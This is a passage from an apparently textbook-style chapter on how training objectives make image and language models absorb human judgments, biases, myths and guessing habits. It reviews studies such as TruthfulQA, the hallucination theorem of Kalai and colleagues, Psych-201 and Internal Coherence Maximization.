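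The other seven tests found nothing significant, including one that compared how strongly the networks associated Black and White people with pleasant things. Many of these tests used fewer than ten pictures per group, so they could easily have missed an association. False positives are also possible, because the researchers used a lenient threshold that about 10% of tests would pass by chance. Running the 15 tests on two networks should therefore have produced about three positive results by chance, but it produced 13.

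Since neither network was trained on labels, Steed and Caliskan suggest that the associations came from how people appear in online photographs. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) explains that this is hard to prevent because self-supervised training, though it avoids biased labels, often needs more images than anyone can check. Both networks Steed and Caliskan tested date from 2020, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current networks.

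These associations are a better example of unwanted structure than forks and food. They match associations that psychologists have measured in people, so learning them could make a network agree more with human judgment. But many people who make such associations would still reject them as a basis for judging job applicants.

### CLIP's blind spots

CLIP learns to pick the right caption out of a batch, and it can usually do this without learning word order, because a batch will rarely contain both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". It can also discard fine visual details that captions leave out, although the camera traces show that it keeps some of them.

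Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's loss, which compares images only with captions, also makes it worse at comparing images with each other. Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) argue in *IsoCLIP* that it does. They kept only the directions that the image and text networks share. In one version of CLIP, this raised the average score for finding images of the same kind from 46.3 to 52.8 across 13 collections. However, it made CLIP worse at finding images from a text description, which is one of its main uses.

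Herzog and Wang (2026) reply in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that the captions already determine the distances between images. A place on a flat map can be located from its distances to several towns. In the same way, if CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, the image's similarities to 512 sufficiently different captions fix its position. This shows that the distances between images are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they match what people want.

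Herzog and Wang's experiments are stronger evidence. When they used a picture of a dog or a cat to search for others of the same animal, CLIP scored 87.1, while DINOv2 scored 81.8 and DINOv3 84.3, although both DINO networks train directly on images. They also kept only the directions along which descriptions of the form "a photo of a [ImageNet category]" vary most. This improved SigLIP, which trains only on image-text pairs, by 5.6 points, and SigLIP2, whose training also compares images with images, by 5.8. If the lack of image comparisons were the main problem, SigLIP should have gained more than SigLIP2.

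Herzog and Wang conclude that the task is ambiguous. An image of a dog and an image of a cat on the same sofa are alike in some ways, and the network has no information that the person searching cares only about the animal. Removing the other directions helps that person, but in tests on driving photographs it reduced CLIP's scores for finding scenes with the same weather by 2.3 points. The researchers accept that they have not completely ruled out misalignment. Still, the equal gains for SigLIP and SigLIP2 suggest that much of what looked like a fault in CLIP's loss is information that only some people want.

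## What next-token prediction rewards and where people would object

CLIP learns from judgments that people had already put into captions. A language model depends on people's writing even more, because almost everything it learns in pretraining comes from text. Next-token prediction rewards the model for assigning a high probability to whatever the writer wrote next. Writers often know their subject, but they also repeat myths, make mistakes and hold prejudices, and the objective rewards the model for predicting those too.

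### The cross-entropy loss

The loss in next-token prediction is called *cross-entropy*. Take some context, such as the first half of a sentence. Let p(w) be the share of texts in which the token w comes next, and let q(w) be the probability the model gives to w. The average loss is

loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where Σ means adding up the terms for every token in the vocabulary. Nobody needs to know p to train a model this way. The training program averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and over a large amount of text this average comes close to the formula.

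The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true shares. To see why, subtract the loss of a perfectly matching model from the loss of any other model. The difference is Σ p(w) ln [p(w)/q(w)]. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1,

−difference = Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)] ≤ Σ p(w) [q(w)/p(w) − 1] = Σ q(w) − Σ p(w) = 0

so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true distribution of continuations. Whether a continuation is correct or good doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

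Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked language models whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. It can't, but GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, answered that it can help. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing this question go on to say yes and 30% say no, the same split as in the bat-and-ball example, and treat each answer as a single token. Three models would have these losses, in nats:

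- one that matches the texts, with 70% on yes: −0.7 ln 0.70 − 0.3 ln 0.30 ≈ 0.61
- one that gives each answer 50%: −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69
- one that gives the truth 95%: −0.7 ln 0.05 − 0.3 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.11

As before, the lowest possible loss is 0.61. The model that is nearly certain of the truth has more than three times that loss, and training would push it back towards the myth.

The answer a user sees also depends on how a program chooses from the model's probabilities. The first model repeats the myth 70% of the time if the program samples from those probabilities, but every time if the program always takes the most likely answer, as Lin and colleagues' tests did.

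The value of p also depends on context, because it is a share of the texts with the same context. If the question appears in a cardiology textbook, nearly all continuations may be correct, and the same loss trains the model to give the right answer. A model can learn both the myth and the truth, along with the kinds of text in which each tends to appear.

### The price of a wrong digit

People judge mistakes partly by their consequences. Suppose a leaflet gives the dose of a drug as 20 mg, and two models both assign "20" a probability of 90%. The first puts the remaining 10% on "25", which would be harmless, and the second puts it on "90", which could kill the patient. Both have a loss of −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11 on this token, because the loss depends only on the probability of the printed number.

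Harmless choices of wording can add much more to the loss. If writers use "dose" and "dosage" equally often at some point in a sentence, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 there, over six times its loss on the number. If one leaflet misprints the dose as 90 mg, a model that gave "90" a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 there, so training on that leaflet makes the model more likely to repeat the dangerous error.

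A model trained on enough correct leaflets will give the wrong dose a very low probability because it is rare in the text. An equally rare spelling mistake would get a similarly low probability. A developer who cares more about the dose than the spelling has to add that preference in some other way.

### Why predicting people takes knowledge

There is still a good case for using next-token prediction as a stand-in for human judgment, because much of what people write expresses judgments, such as film reviews, exam feedback, court rulings and corrections. To predict a teacher's comment on an essay, it helps to know what is wrong with the essay and what that teacher would notice. A model that predicts such text well has to capture something of how people judge, even though nobody was asked to provide judgments for its training.

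Predicting people can also require keeping track of what they believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 41 language models with short stories. In a typical one, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The story ends with words such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as the next word. "Box" should be more likely if John was away.

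For 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on what the character knew. The best models favoured the right word in 74.5% of the stories, compared with about 82.7% for people. The models' average was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Fine-tuning on instructions made no significant difference, which suggests that most of the ability came from pretraining. The models were fairly small by current standards. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story said what John "thinks" than when it said where he looks. Base models can also predict many of the choices people make in psychology experiments.

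Google's chatbot Meena provided early evidence that better prediction goes with output people rate highly. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, solely to predict the next token of each reply. They measured its loss as *perplexity*, *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Their best version had a perplexity of 10.2, so its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely word pieces.

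Crowd workers then judged whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers added the second question because a program that always replied "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. They averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies into one score. In one test, the models replied to 1,477 fixed openings. In another, workers held 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns with each model, about anything they liked.

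Versions of Meena with lower perplexity got higher scores. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores between versions in free conversations and 94% in those with fixed openings. The best version scored 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people talking to one another.

The relationship is very close, but it covers a narrow range. All the versions learned from the same conversations, and the test was mostly small talk. The fixed openings included no arithmetic or demanding factual questions. Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. Workers were told to mark factual errors as not making sense, but also to rely on common sense, so they would probably have missed a popular myth.

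The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't mean that a model's most likely reply is its best one. When the researchers searched for the most likely replies to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got lines such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Replies drawn at random from the model's probabilities were much less likely and much more interesting. Low perplexity gave Meena a good range of replies, but people still had to decide how to choose among them. The team later raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% without further training by changing how they drew replies and adding a rule that blocked repetition.

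### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a myth or misconception. The paper calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely to appear in text like the model's training data. Lin and colleagues counted any answer that said nothing false as truthful, including "no comment".

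The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The other 42% of its answers were both false and informative, the kind most likely to mislead someone. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. We would expect this from the loss, because a larger model can match its training text more closely, including the superstitions.

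The researchers also tested whether the questions were confusing for reasons unrelated to myths. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The inverse trend also appeared in a second family of models that the team had not used when choosing questions. These results make imitation the most likely explanation for much of the problem, although they can't rule out other weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

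The 58% shows that GPT-3 repeats many myths when questions are designed to elicit them, but it is not GPT-3's general rate of truthfulness. The researchers dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 using what they had learned.

GPT-3's truthfulness also changed with the prompt, but the share of its answers that were both true and informative did not. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness therefore raised it mainly by producing more answers that contained no false claims but little information.

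Post-training has since reduced this problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training makes less frequent. According to *DISCO* (2025), the test's creators have removed outdated questions and now recommend a version in which a model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. The original questions have been public since 2021, so a high score today could partly reflect answers that were in the training text.

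*DISCO* gives an example that comes from advertising rather than traditional myth. Models often answer "Gillette" when asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get, probably because the company's slogan appears so often in their training data. Frequently repeated text counts for a lot in the next-token prediction loss, and companies pay to have their slogans repeated.

### Associations in text

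Text can pass on social associations even when everything in it is true. For instance, accurate articles about physics may mention more men than women.

Researchers first measured this in *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers and generally give similar lists to words that occur together. As *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts, Caliskan and colleagues showed in 2017 that embeddings trained on large public collections, such as Wikipedia and Google News, reproduced biases that psychologists had already found in people. Their method replaces the response times in a psychological test with similarities between words, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains. Steed and Caliskan later applied the method to photographs.

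In one example from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were more closely associated with science than the corresponding words for women were.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for using such associations. If 80% of the sentences that begin "The engineer said that" continue with "he", the loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 80%. The arithmetic is the same as in the coughing example, but there is no false statement to correct. The 80% may accurately reflect whom people have written about. People may still object to a model that relies on it, as they would to the associations that image networks learn.

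A program can make the association stronger than it was in the text, depending on how it uses the probabilities. If it always picks the most likely word, a word with an 80% probability is chosen 100% of the time. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* mentions a similar effect in image-labeling models, which showed more gender bias than their training data.

Word embeddings are much simpler than current language models, and post-training can discourage a model from stating stereotypes. We therefore can't infer much from the 2017 results about how strong these associations are in a current model's answers, but the results do show that ordinary text is enough to produce the associations.

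### Likely answers in place of right ones

A model can repeat myths from its training text, but it can also make errors that nobody would write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models would do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is should make no difference.

One of their tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "time" becomes "ujnf". Decoding requires no guesswork, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other.

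McCoy and colleagues explain their prediction with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

P(input given answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded letters, and the second how common the answer is in general. If the model could work out the first factor perfectly, every wrong answer would get zero and the second factor wouldn't matter. But suppose the model is unsure of the cipher, so the first factor is only nine times as high for "emit" as for "time", and "time" is 50 times as common in text. The products are 9 × 1 for "emit" and 1 × 50 for "time", so "time" gets 50/59, or about 85%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training on prediction should lead a model to behave similarly, not that the model carries out this calculation.

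GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53% respectively. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

How common the task was also mattered. That message used a shift of 12, but GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which people on forums use to hide spoilers and which is over 100 times as common online. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, much more reliably than multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

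GPT-4 had already been through post-training, so these tests don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues attribute the results to pretraining because it is by far the longer stage and because they had predicted the pattern from the pretraining objective. The second reason is stronger because the theory could easily have failed on tasks so unlike ordinary writing.

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The new model did much better on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On some tasks the difference showed up only in the number of tokens the model used. For example, forming acronyms from the second letters of words took far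 more tokens than using the first letters, though the model was almost as accurate (99.9% versus 100%).

Other researchers have found the same weakness on less familiar tasks. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, gave six models the rules of Befunge, an obscure programming language, and asked for a program to calculate factorials. This is easy in Python, but none of the models, including o1, produced a working program. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates general instructions for a task and found that, on ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts. Better instructions can therefore partly make up for a lack of training examples.

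These models are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and a model that can write and run code can decode a cipher with a program instead of relying on which text is likely. The effect probably matters more now in tasks that a short program can't do, such as transcribing an unusual name or summarising a contract with one odd clause.

### Guesses in place of missing facts

Language models also make up facts, which researchers call *hallucination*. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

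A model trained on next-token prediction would produce false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Suppose it has to continue the sentence "Her birthday is", and the training text never gave this woman's birthday. People who write those words normally know the date and state it, so the model should predict a date. Nothing in the training text indicates which one, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 days the same probability, for a loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9. A program that draws an answer from these probabilities will confidently state a date and be wrong 364 times out of 365.

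When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a person would prefer that it say "I don't know", but the loss penalizes that answer. If the model gave 99% probability to "I don't know" and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the 365 dates, its loss would be ln 36,500 ≈ 10.5 whenever the text stated a date. Writers who don't know a birthday usually don't mention it, so the training text has few examples of people saying they don't know one.

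Kalai and colleagues turned this into a general result by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Suppose we show a model a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that

rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of errors in recognising − two correction terms

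One correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The other measures how poorly *calibrated* the model is. A well-calibrated model assigns probabilities that match how often things are true, just as it rains on 30% of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. Training also reduces this second correction, because if a model were systematically overconfident or underconfident, rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss.

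A well-calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false birthdays. For facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a sample contains many things only once, there are probably many more that it doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier, simpler version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

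According to the theorem, a model that lacks the facts cannot both avoid hallucinating and be well calibrated as a predictor of text. This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would predict text very poorly.

Reasoning helps with some errors. DeepSeek-V3 often said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled out the word and found one. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that the training text didn't contain.

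### The loss, the text and later scoring

Pretraining produces these four kinds of error for different reasons. To separate them, we can imagine two changes, a model that matches today's text perfectly and a model like today's trained on text with no false statements:

| Error | Perfect match to today's text | Text with no false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating myths | Remains | Mostly disappears |
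| Social associations | Remain | Remain, because true statements can carry them |
| Preferring likely answers | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Inventing facts | Mostly disappears | Remains |

Better prediction can't fix the first two problems, because the text contains what people object to. This is why larger models did worse on the questions about myths. The other two come from what a model has failed to learn, so they should shrink as it improves. But they may never disappear, since Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect match would require a prohibitively large amount of training data. The loss contributes to all four problems, because it rewards copying the text accurately in the first two cases and spreading probability over the possible answers in the others.

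A developer who wants fewer myths can therefore filter the text, or add material meant to shape the model's values, without changing the loss. It is harder to stop the model from inventing facts this way, because a birthday missing from the text is not a fault in any particular document.

Scoring after pretraining can help with both, but it can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a birthday and no chance if it says "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores on these tests will tend to get models that guess.

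One proposal is to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. For a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. A model that is exactly 90% sure can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, so it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This scoring penalizes wrong answers, which next-token prediction doesn't do. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and it should be higher for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz.

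The argument about scoring is less well supported than the one about pretraining. The researchers prove that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but they don't measure how much such tests contribute to hallucination in finished models.

### Hidden words and rewarded reasoning

Other ways of training on text might avoid some of these problems, but an older one, *masked-word prediction*, has the same problem with common myths. A program hides some of the words in a passage, and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. RoBERTa, which McCoy and colleagues used to make some of their unlikely sentences, learned this way. The loss is again cross-entropy, so the best model gives each hidden word the probability with which writers would use it there. The model has more context, but if 70% of writers would put the myth in the gap, the best model still gives the myth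 a probability of 70%.

Two methods from 2025 reward a model for reasoning before it predicts. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), the model writes its reasoning and then predicts the next token. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise.

This change of target could make things worse. In the coughing example, a model that always says yes earns an average reward of 0.70. One that says yes 70% of the time earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and one that always tells the truth earns 0.30. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the whole range of what people write, while this reward favours whatever is most common. If the model works out by reasoning that the text is a cardiology textbook, the most common answer may be the right one, but the reward still depends on what the text says.

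Dong and colleagues trained on mathematics, where the most likely continuation is usually the correct one. On the hardest tokens, their model predicted correctly 23.75% of the time, compared with 20.43% for the starting model when it predicted directly. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1%. The starting model had already learned to reason, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could replace ordinary pretraining.

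*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to cross-entropy. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next token. Its reward is the log-probability it then assigns to the actual next token, minus the log-probability assigned by a slightly older version of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the two probabilities are 40% and 20%, the reward is ln 0.40 − ln 0.20 ≈ 0.69.

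The average reward provably equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so this method doesn't change what the model approximates. Suppose the version without reasoning already matches the texts about coughing, with a loss of 0.61. If reasoning led the model to the truth with 95% confidence, its loss would be 2.11. The average reward would then be 0.61 − 2.11 = −1.50, so training would discourage that reasoning even if it were sound.

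The method does improve reasoning where the text is usually right. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used it to raise a small base model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. The advantage remained after all the models received the same post-training (42.5 compared with 39.9).

Han and colleagues argue that next-token prediction lets a model rely on superficial patterns. They propose a bigger change, in which the model is first rewarded for solving artificial tasks and only later trained on natural language. The target would then be a correct solution instead of the text people wrote, so the model would no longer be rewarded for repeating their myths. But this requires tasks whose answers a program can check. No such program exists for judging whether an apology sounds sincere, so a developer would still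 have to ask people or train the model to predict what they write.

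## Human judgments inside language models before fine-tuning

A model that learns to predict text picks up people's false beliefs and mistakes along with their knowledge. This is a drawback when the model gives advice, but it should help the model predict what people do. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. It has 3.5 times as many participants as its predecessor, Psych-101, and covers more ages and countries.

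### Predicting people before and after post-training

Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and how they responded. The researchers scored each model by its average loss on the responses. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions post-trained to follow instructions, reason or process images.

The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The researchers measured the effect by dividing the difference between the two models' average losses by the spread of those losses. The average effects were small, at 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. If the losses followed two bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the base model was lower than a random loss from the post-trained one about 53% of the time. The result is convincing mainly because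 it holds across model families, sizes and types of post-training. The format of the transcripts doesn't explain it, because post-trained models did even worse in the chat format they normally receive.

Post-training could raise the loss just by making a model's answers less random. Suppose 70% of participants choose option A and 30% choose B. A base model that gives A 65% has an average loss of 0.62, and a post-trained model that gives A 95% has a loss of 0.93. Both models rank A first, so both predict the participant's choice correctly 70% of the time. If less random answers were the whole problem, post-trained models should be at least as accurate as base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that accuracy fell too, so post-training had also changed which response the models ranked first. This rules out lower randomness as the only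 cause, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from it.

The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, with instruction tuning producing a gap of 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, and the post-trained versions did not keep up. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the rules of thumb people reason with, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

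Base models seem to capture people in general better than they capture individuals. Their predictions barely changed (effects were between −0.02 and 0.02) when each transcript began with a short interview that gave details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interview didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on the human choices in Psych-101. It predicted people in Psych-201 experiments outside its training data better than it did before fine-tuning, with an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The damage from further training therefore comes from what developers usually train for. The benefit of training on human choices is less certain for other models, since most of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned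 models did not beat their best base model on unfamiliar experiments.

Some critics deny that Centaur reveals much about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method would probably work on any data with statistical regularities, including data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't show whether a system thinks. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less if it is used as a stand-in for human judgment, because a stand-in only has to give the right outputs. Still, a model that reaches those outputs differently from people may go wrong in situations nobody has tested.

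### Where post-trained models come closer to people

Smaller studies have found mixed results. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. For one pair of models, the correlation with people's decisions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 in bargaining after post-training, but rose from 0.15 to 0.23 in persuasion. The correlation in persuasion also rose for several other pairs.

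Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested how repeating a word affects its classification. Fifteen models classified nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between. In base models, repetition made the right answer much more likely, however many words came in between. In most instruction-tuned models, the benefit shrank as the interval grew, and in two of them repetition ended up making the right answer less likely. Forty people did the same task, and their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds. Their benefit also shrank as the interval grew, as in most instruction-tuned models, but repetition always helped them, as it did the base models.

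The choice of measure can reverse the result. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed human conversations in which other researchers had replaced one speaker's lines with lines from 16 models. Eberstadt measured how often each reply reused grammatical patterns from the previous line. Base models reused them about as often as people did or slightly more, while every instruction-tuned model reused them clearly more often. But a reply with more grammatical structure has more chances to overlap with the previous line. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the instruction-tuned models reused fewer patterns than the base models, and the base models were no longer the closer match to people.

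None of these studies is as broad as Psych-201, so they don't overturn its main result. But they show that how human-like a model is depends on the task and the measure, and that a base model is not simply a copy of a person that post-training makes less accurate.

### Answering and assessing

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and post-training moves it towards answers that are correct or that people prefer. Which of these should be called human judgment is an open question.

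Base models are the better stand-ins for human judgment if that means the judgments people actually make. A model that predicts people's mistakes could show a teacher which ones a class will make, while a model that always gives the sensible answer would be useless for this. Binz and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as simulated patients for psychiatrists to practise on.

Post-trained models are the better stand-ins for human judgment if that means the judgments people would stand by. Preference training still resembles pretraining in that it fits a model to choices people made, although these people were assessing answers instead of giving their own. Someone who blurts out "ten cents" in response to the bat-and-ball problem may well prefer an answer of five cents that shows the working, and both responses are human judgments. Training for correct answers often doesn't need a person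 to judge them, since a program can check a sum.

For a developer who wants to replace human raters, people's assessments matter more than the answers they give without thinking. Pretraining text contains many assessments, so a base model may have learned to predict those too. The practical problem is eliciting them from a model that only continues text, without first collecting the human labels that the method is supposed to replace.

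### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A base model labels a set of examples by itself, and the researchers then fine-tune the same model on those labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other.

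Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false:

- A recipe with quantities is more helpful than one without.
- A recipe without quantities is more helpful than one with them.
- Directions with street names are more helpful than directions without.
- Directions without street names are more helpful than directions with them.

If the labels are true, false, true and false, they all fit the ordinary idea of helpfulness, so a person or a model that had learned the idea could guess any one of them from the other three. The other three would be little help if the labels were true, false, false and true, because no familiar idea connects them.

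The score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where the model computes each label's probability after reading all the other labelled examples, and α is a weight that the researchers usually set between 20 and 50. Say the model gives each label a probability of 90% in the sensible set and 50% in the muddled one. With α at 50, the sensible set scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −21, and the muddled one scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −139.

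There is a way to cheat. If all four labels are "true", each is very easy to predict, perhaps at 95%, which gives 50 × 4 × ln 0.95 ≈ −10. The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, so the final score is −14, still better than −21. The penalty alone is too weak to prevent this, so the program also repairs contradictions directly. The full procedure is:

1. The program picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
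2. It picks another example, shows the model the examples labelled so far, and takes the label the model finds most probable. It sometimes returns to an example that already has a label, which allows it to correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, to avoid getting stuck, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

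Wen and colleagues tried ICM on three kinds of judgment: whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They used base models from the Llama 3 family. The table shows accuracy on new examples. The reference labels are the known right answers for the first two tasks and ordinary human annotations for the third.

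| Judgment | Base model asked directly | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Mathematics | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched the right answers on the first two tasks and beat human annotations on the third, helpfulness. The helpfulness comparison slightly favors ICM, because each training annotation came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. A model that has learned from many people's views could well predict a majority better than one annotator does.

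Human judgment was a poor standard on another task. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post about 60% of the time. A model using ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, as was one using the true answers. ICM had drawn out what the model knew about writing, and matching the annotators' judgments would have made the labels less accurate.

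The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. For each of 5,000 pairs of outputs, the base model labelled which one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a *reward model*, which scores answers, on these labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained from Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another Anthropic reward model rather than from people, so the test shows that ICM can replace human labels in training but gives only indirect evidence that people would like the results.

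In this experiment, people still chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", which specified what the model should look for, and wrote the rule about contradictions. Wen and colleagues also expect that people will have to check whether a model interprets such words as intended.

ICM can fail completely when the model would not think of the desired judgment by default. The researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in the task indicated this preference. Many real preferences are similar. A company may want its assistant to avoid a competitor's name or never to give legal advice, and ICM can't discover such a rule by making labels coherent.

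### How much of the credit belongs to ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that much simpler methods work nearly as well. Putting a few randomly labelled examples before each question recovered 53% to 93% of the difference between asking the base model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. For helpfulness, a single randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

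A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the difference without searching for labels that predict one another. It took much less computation than ICM, which needed hours on four powerful processors to label 256 examples.

They also found problems with the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the rule about contradictions used the correct answers, because it required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" are all wrong. If the model could tell that one of them was wrong, the rule marked the others wrong as well. The truthfulness result in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The original prompts also ended with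 a stray space, which made the base models' performance when asked directly look worse than it was.

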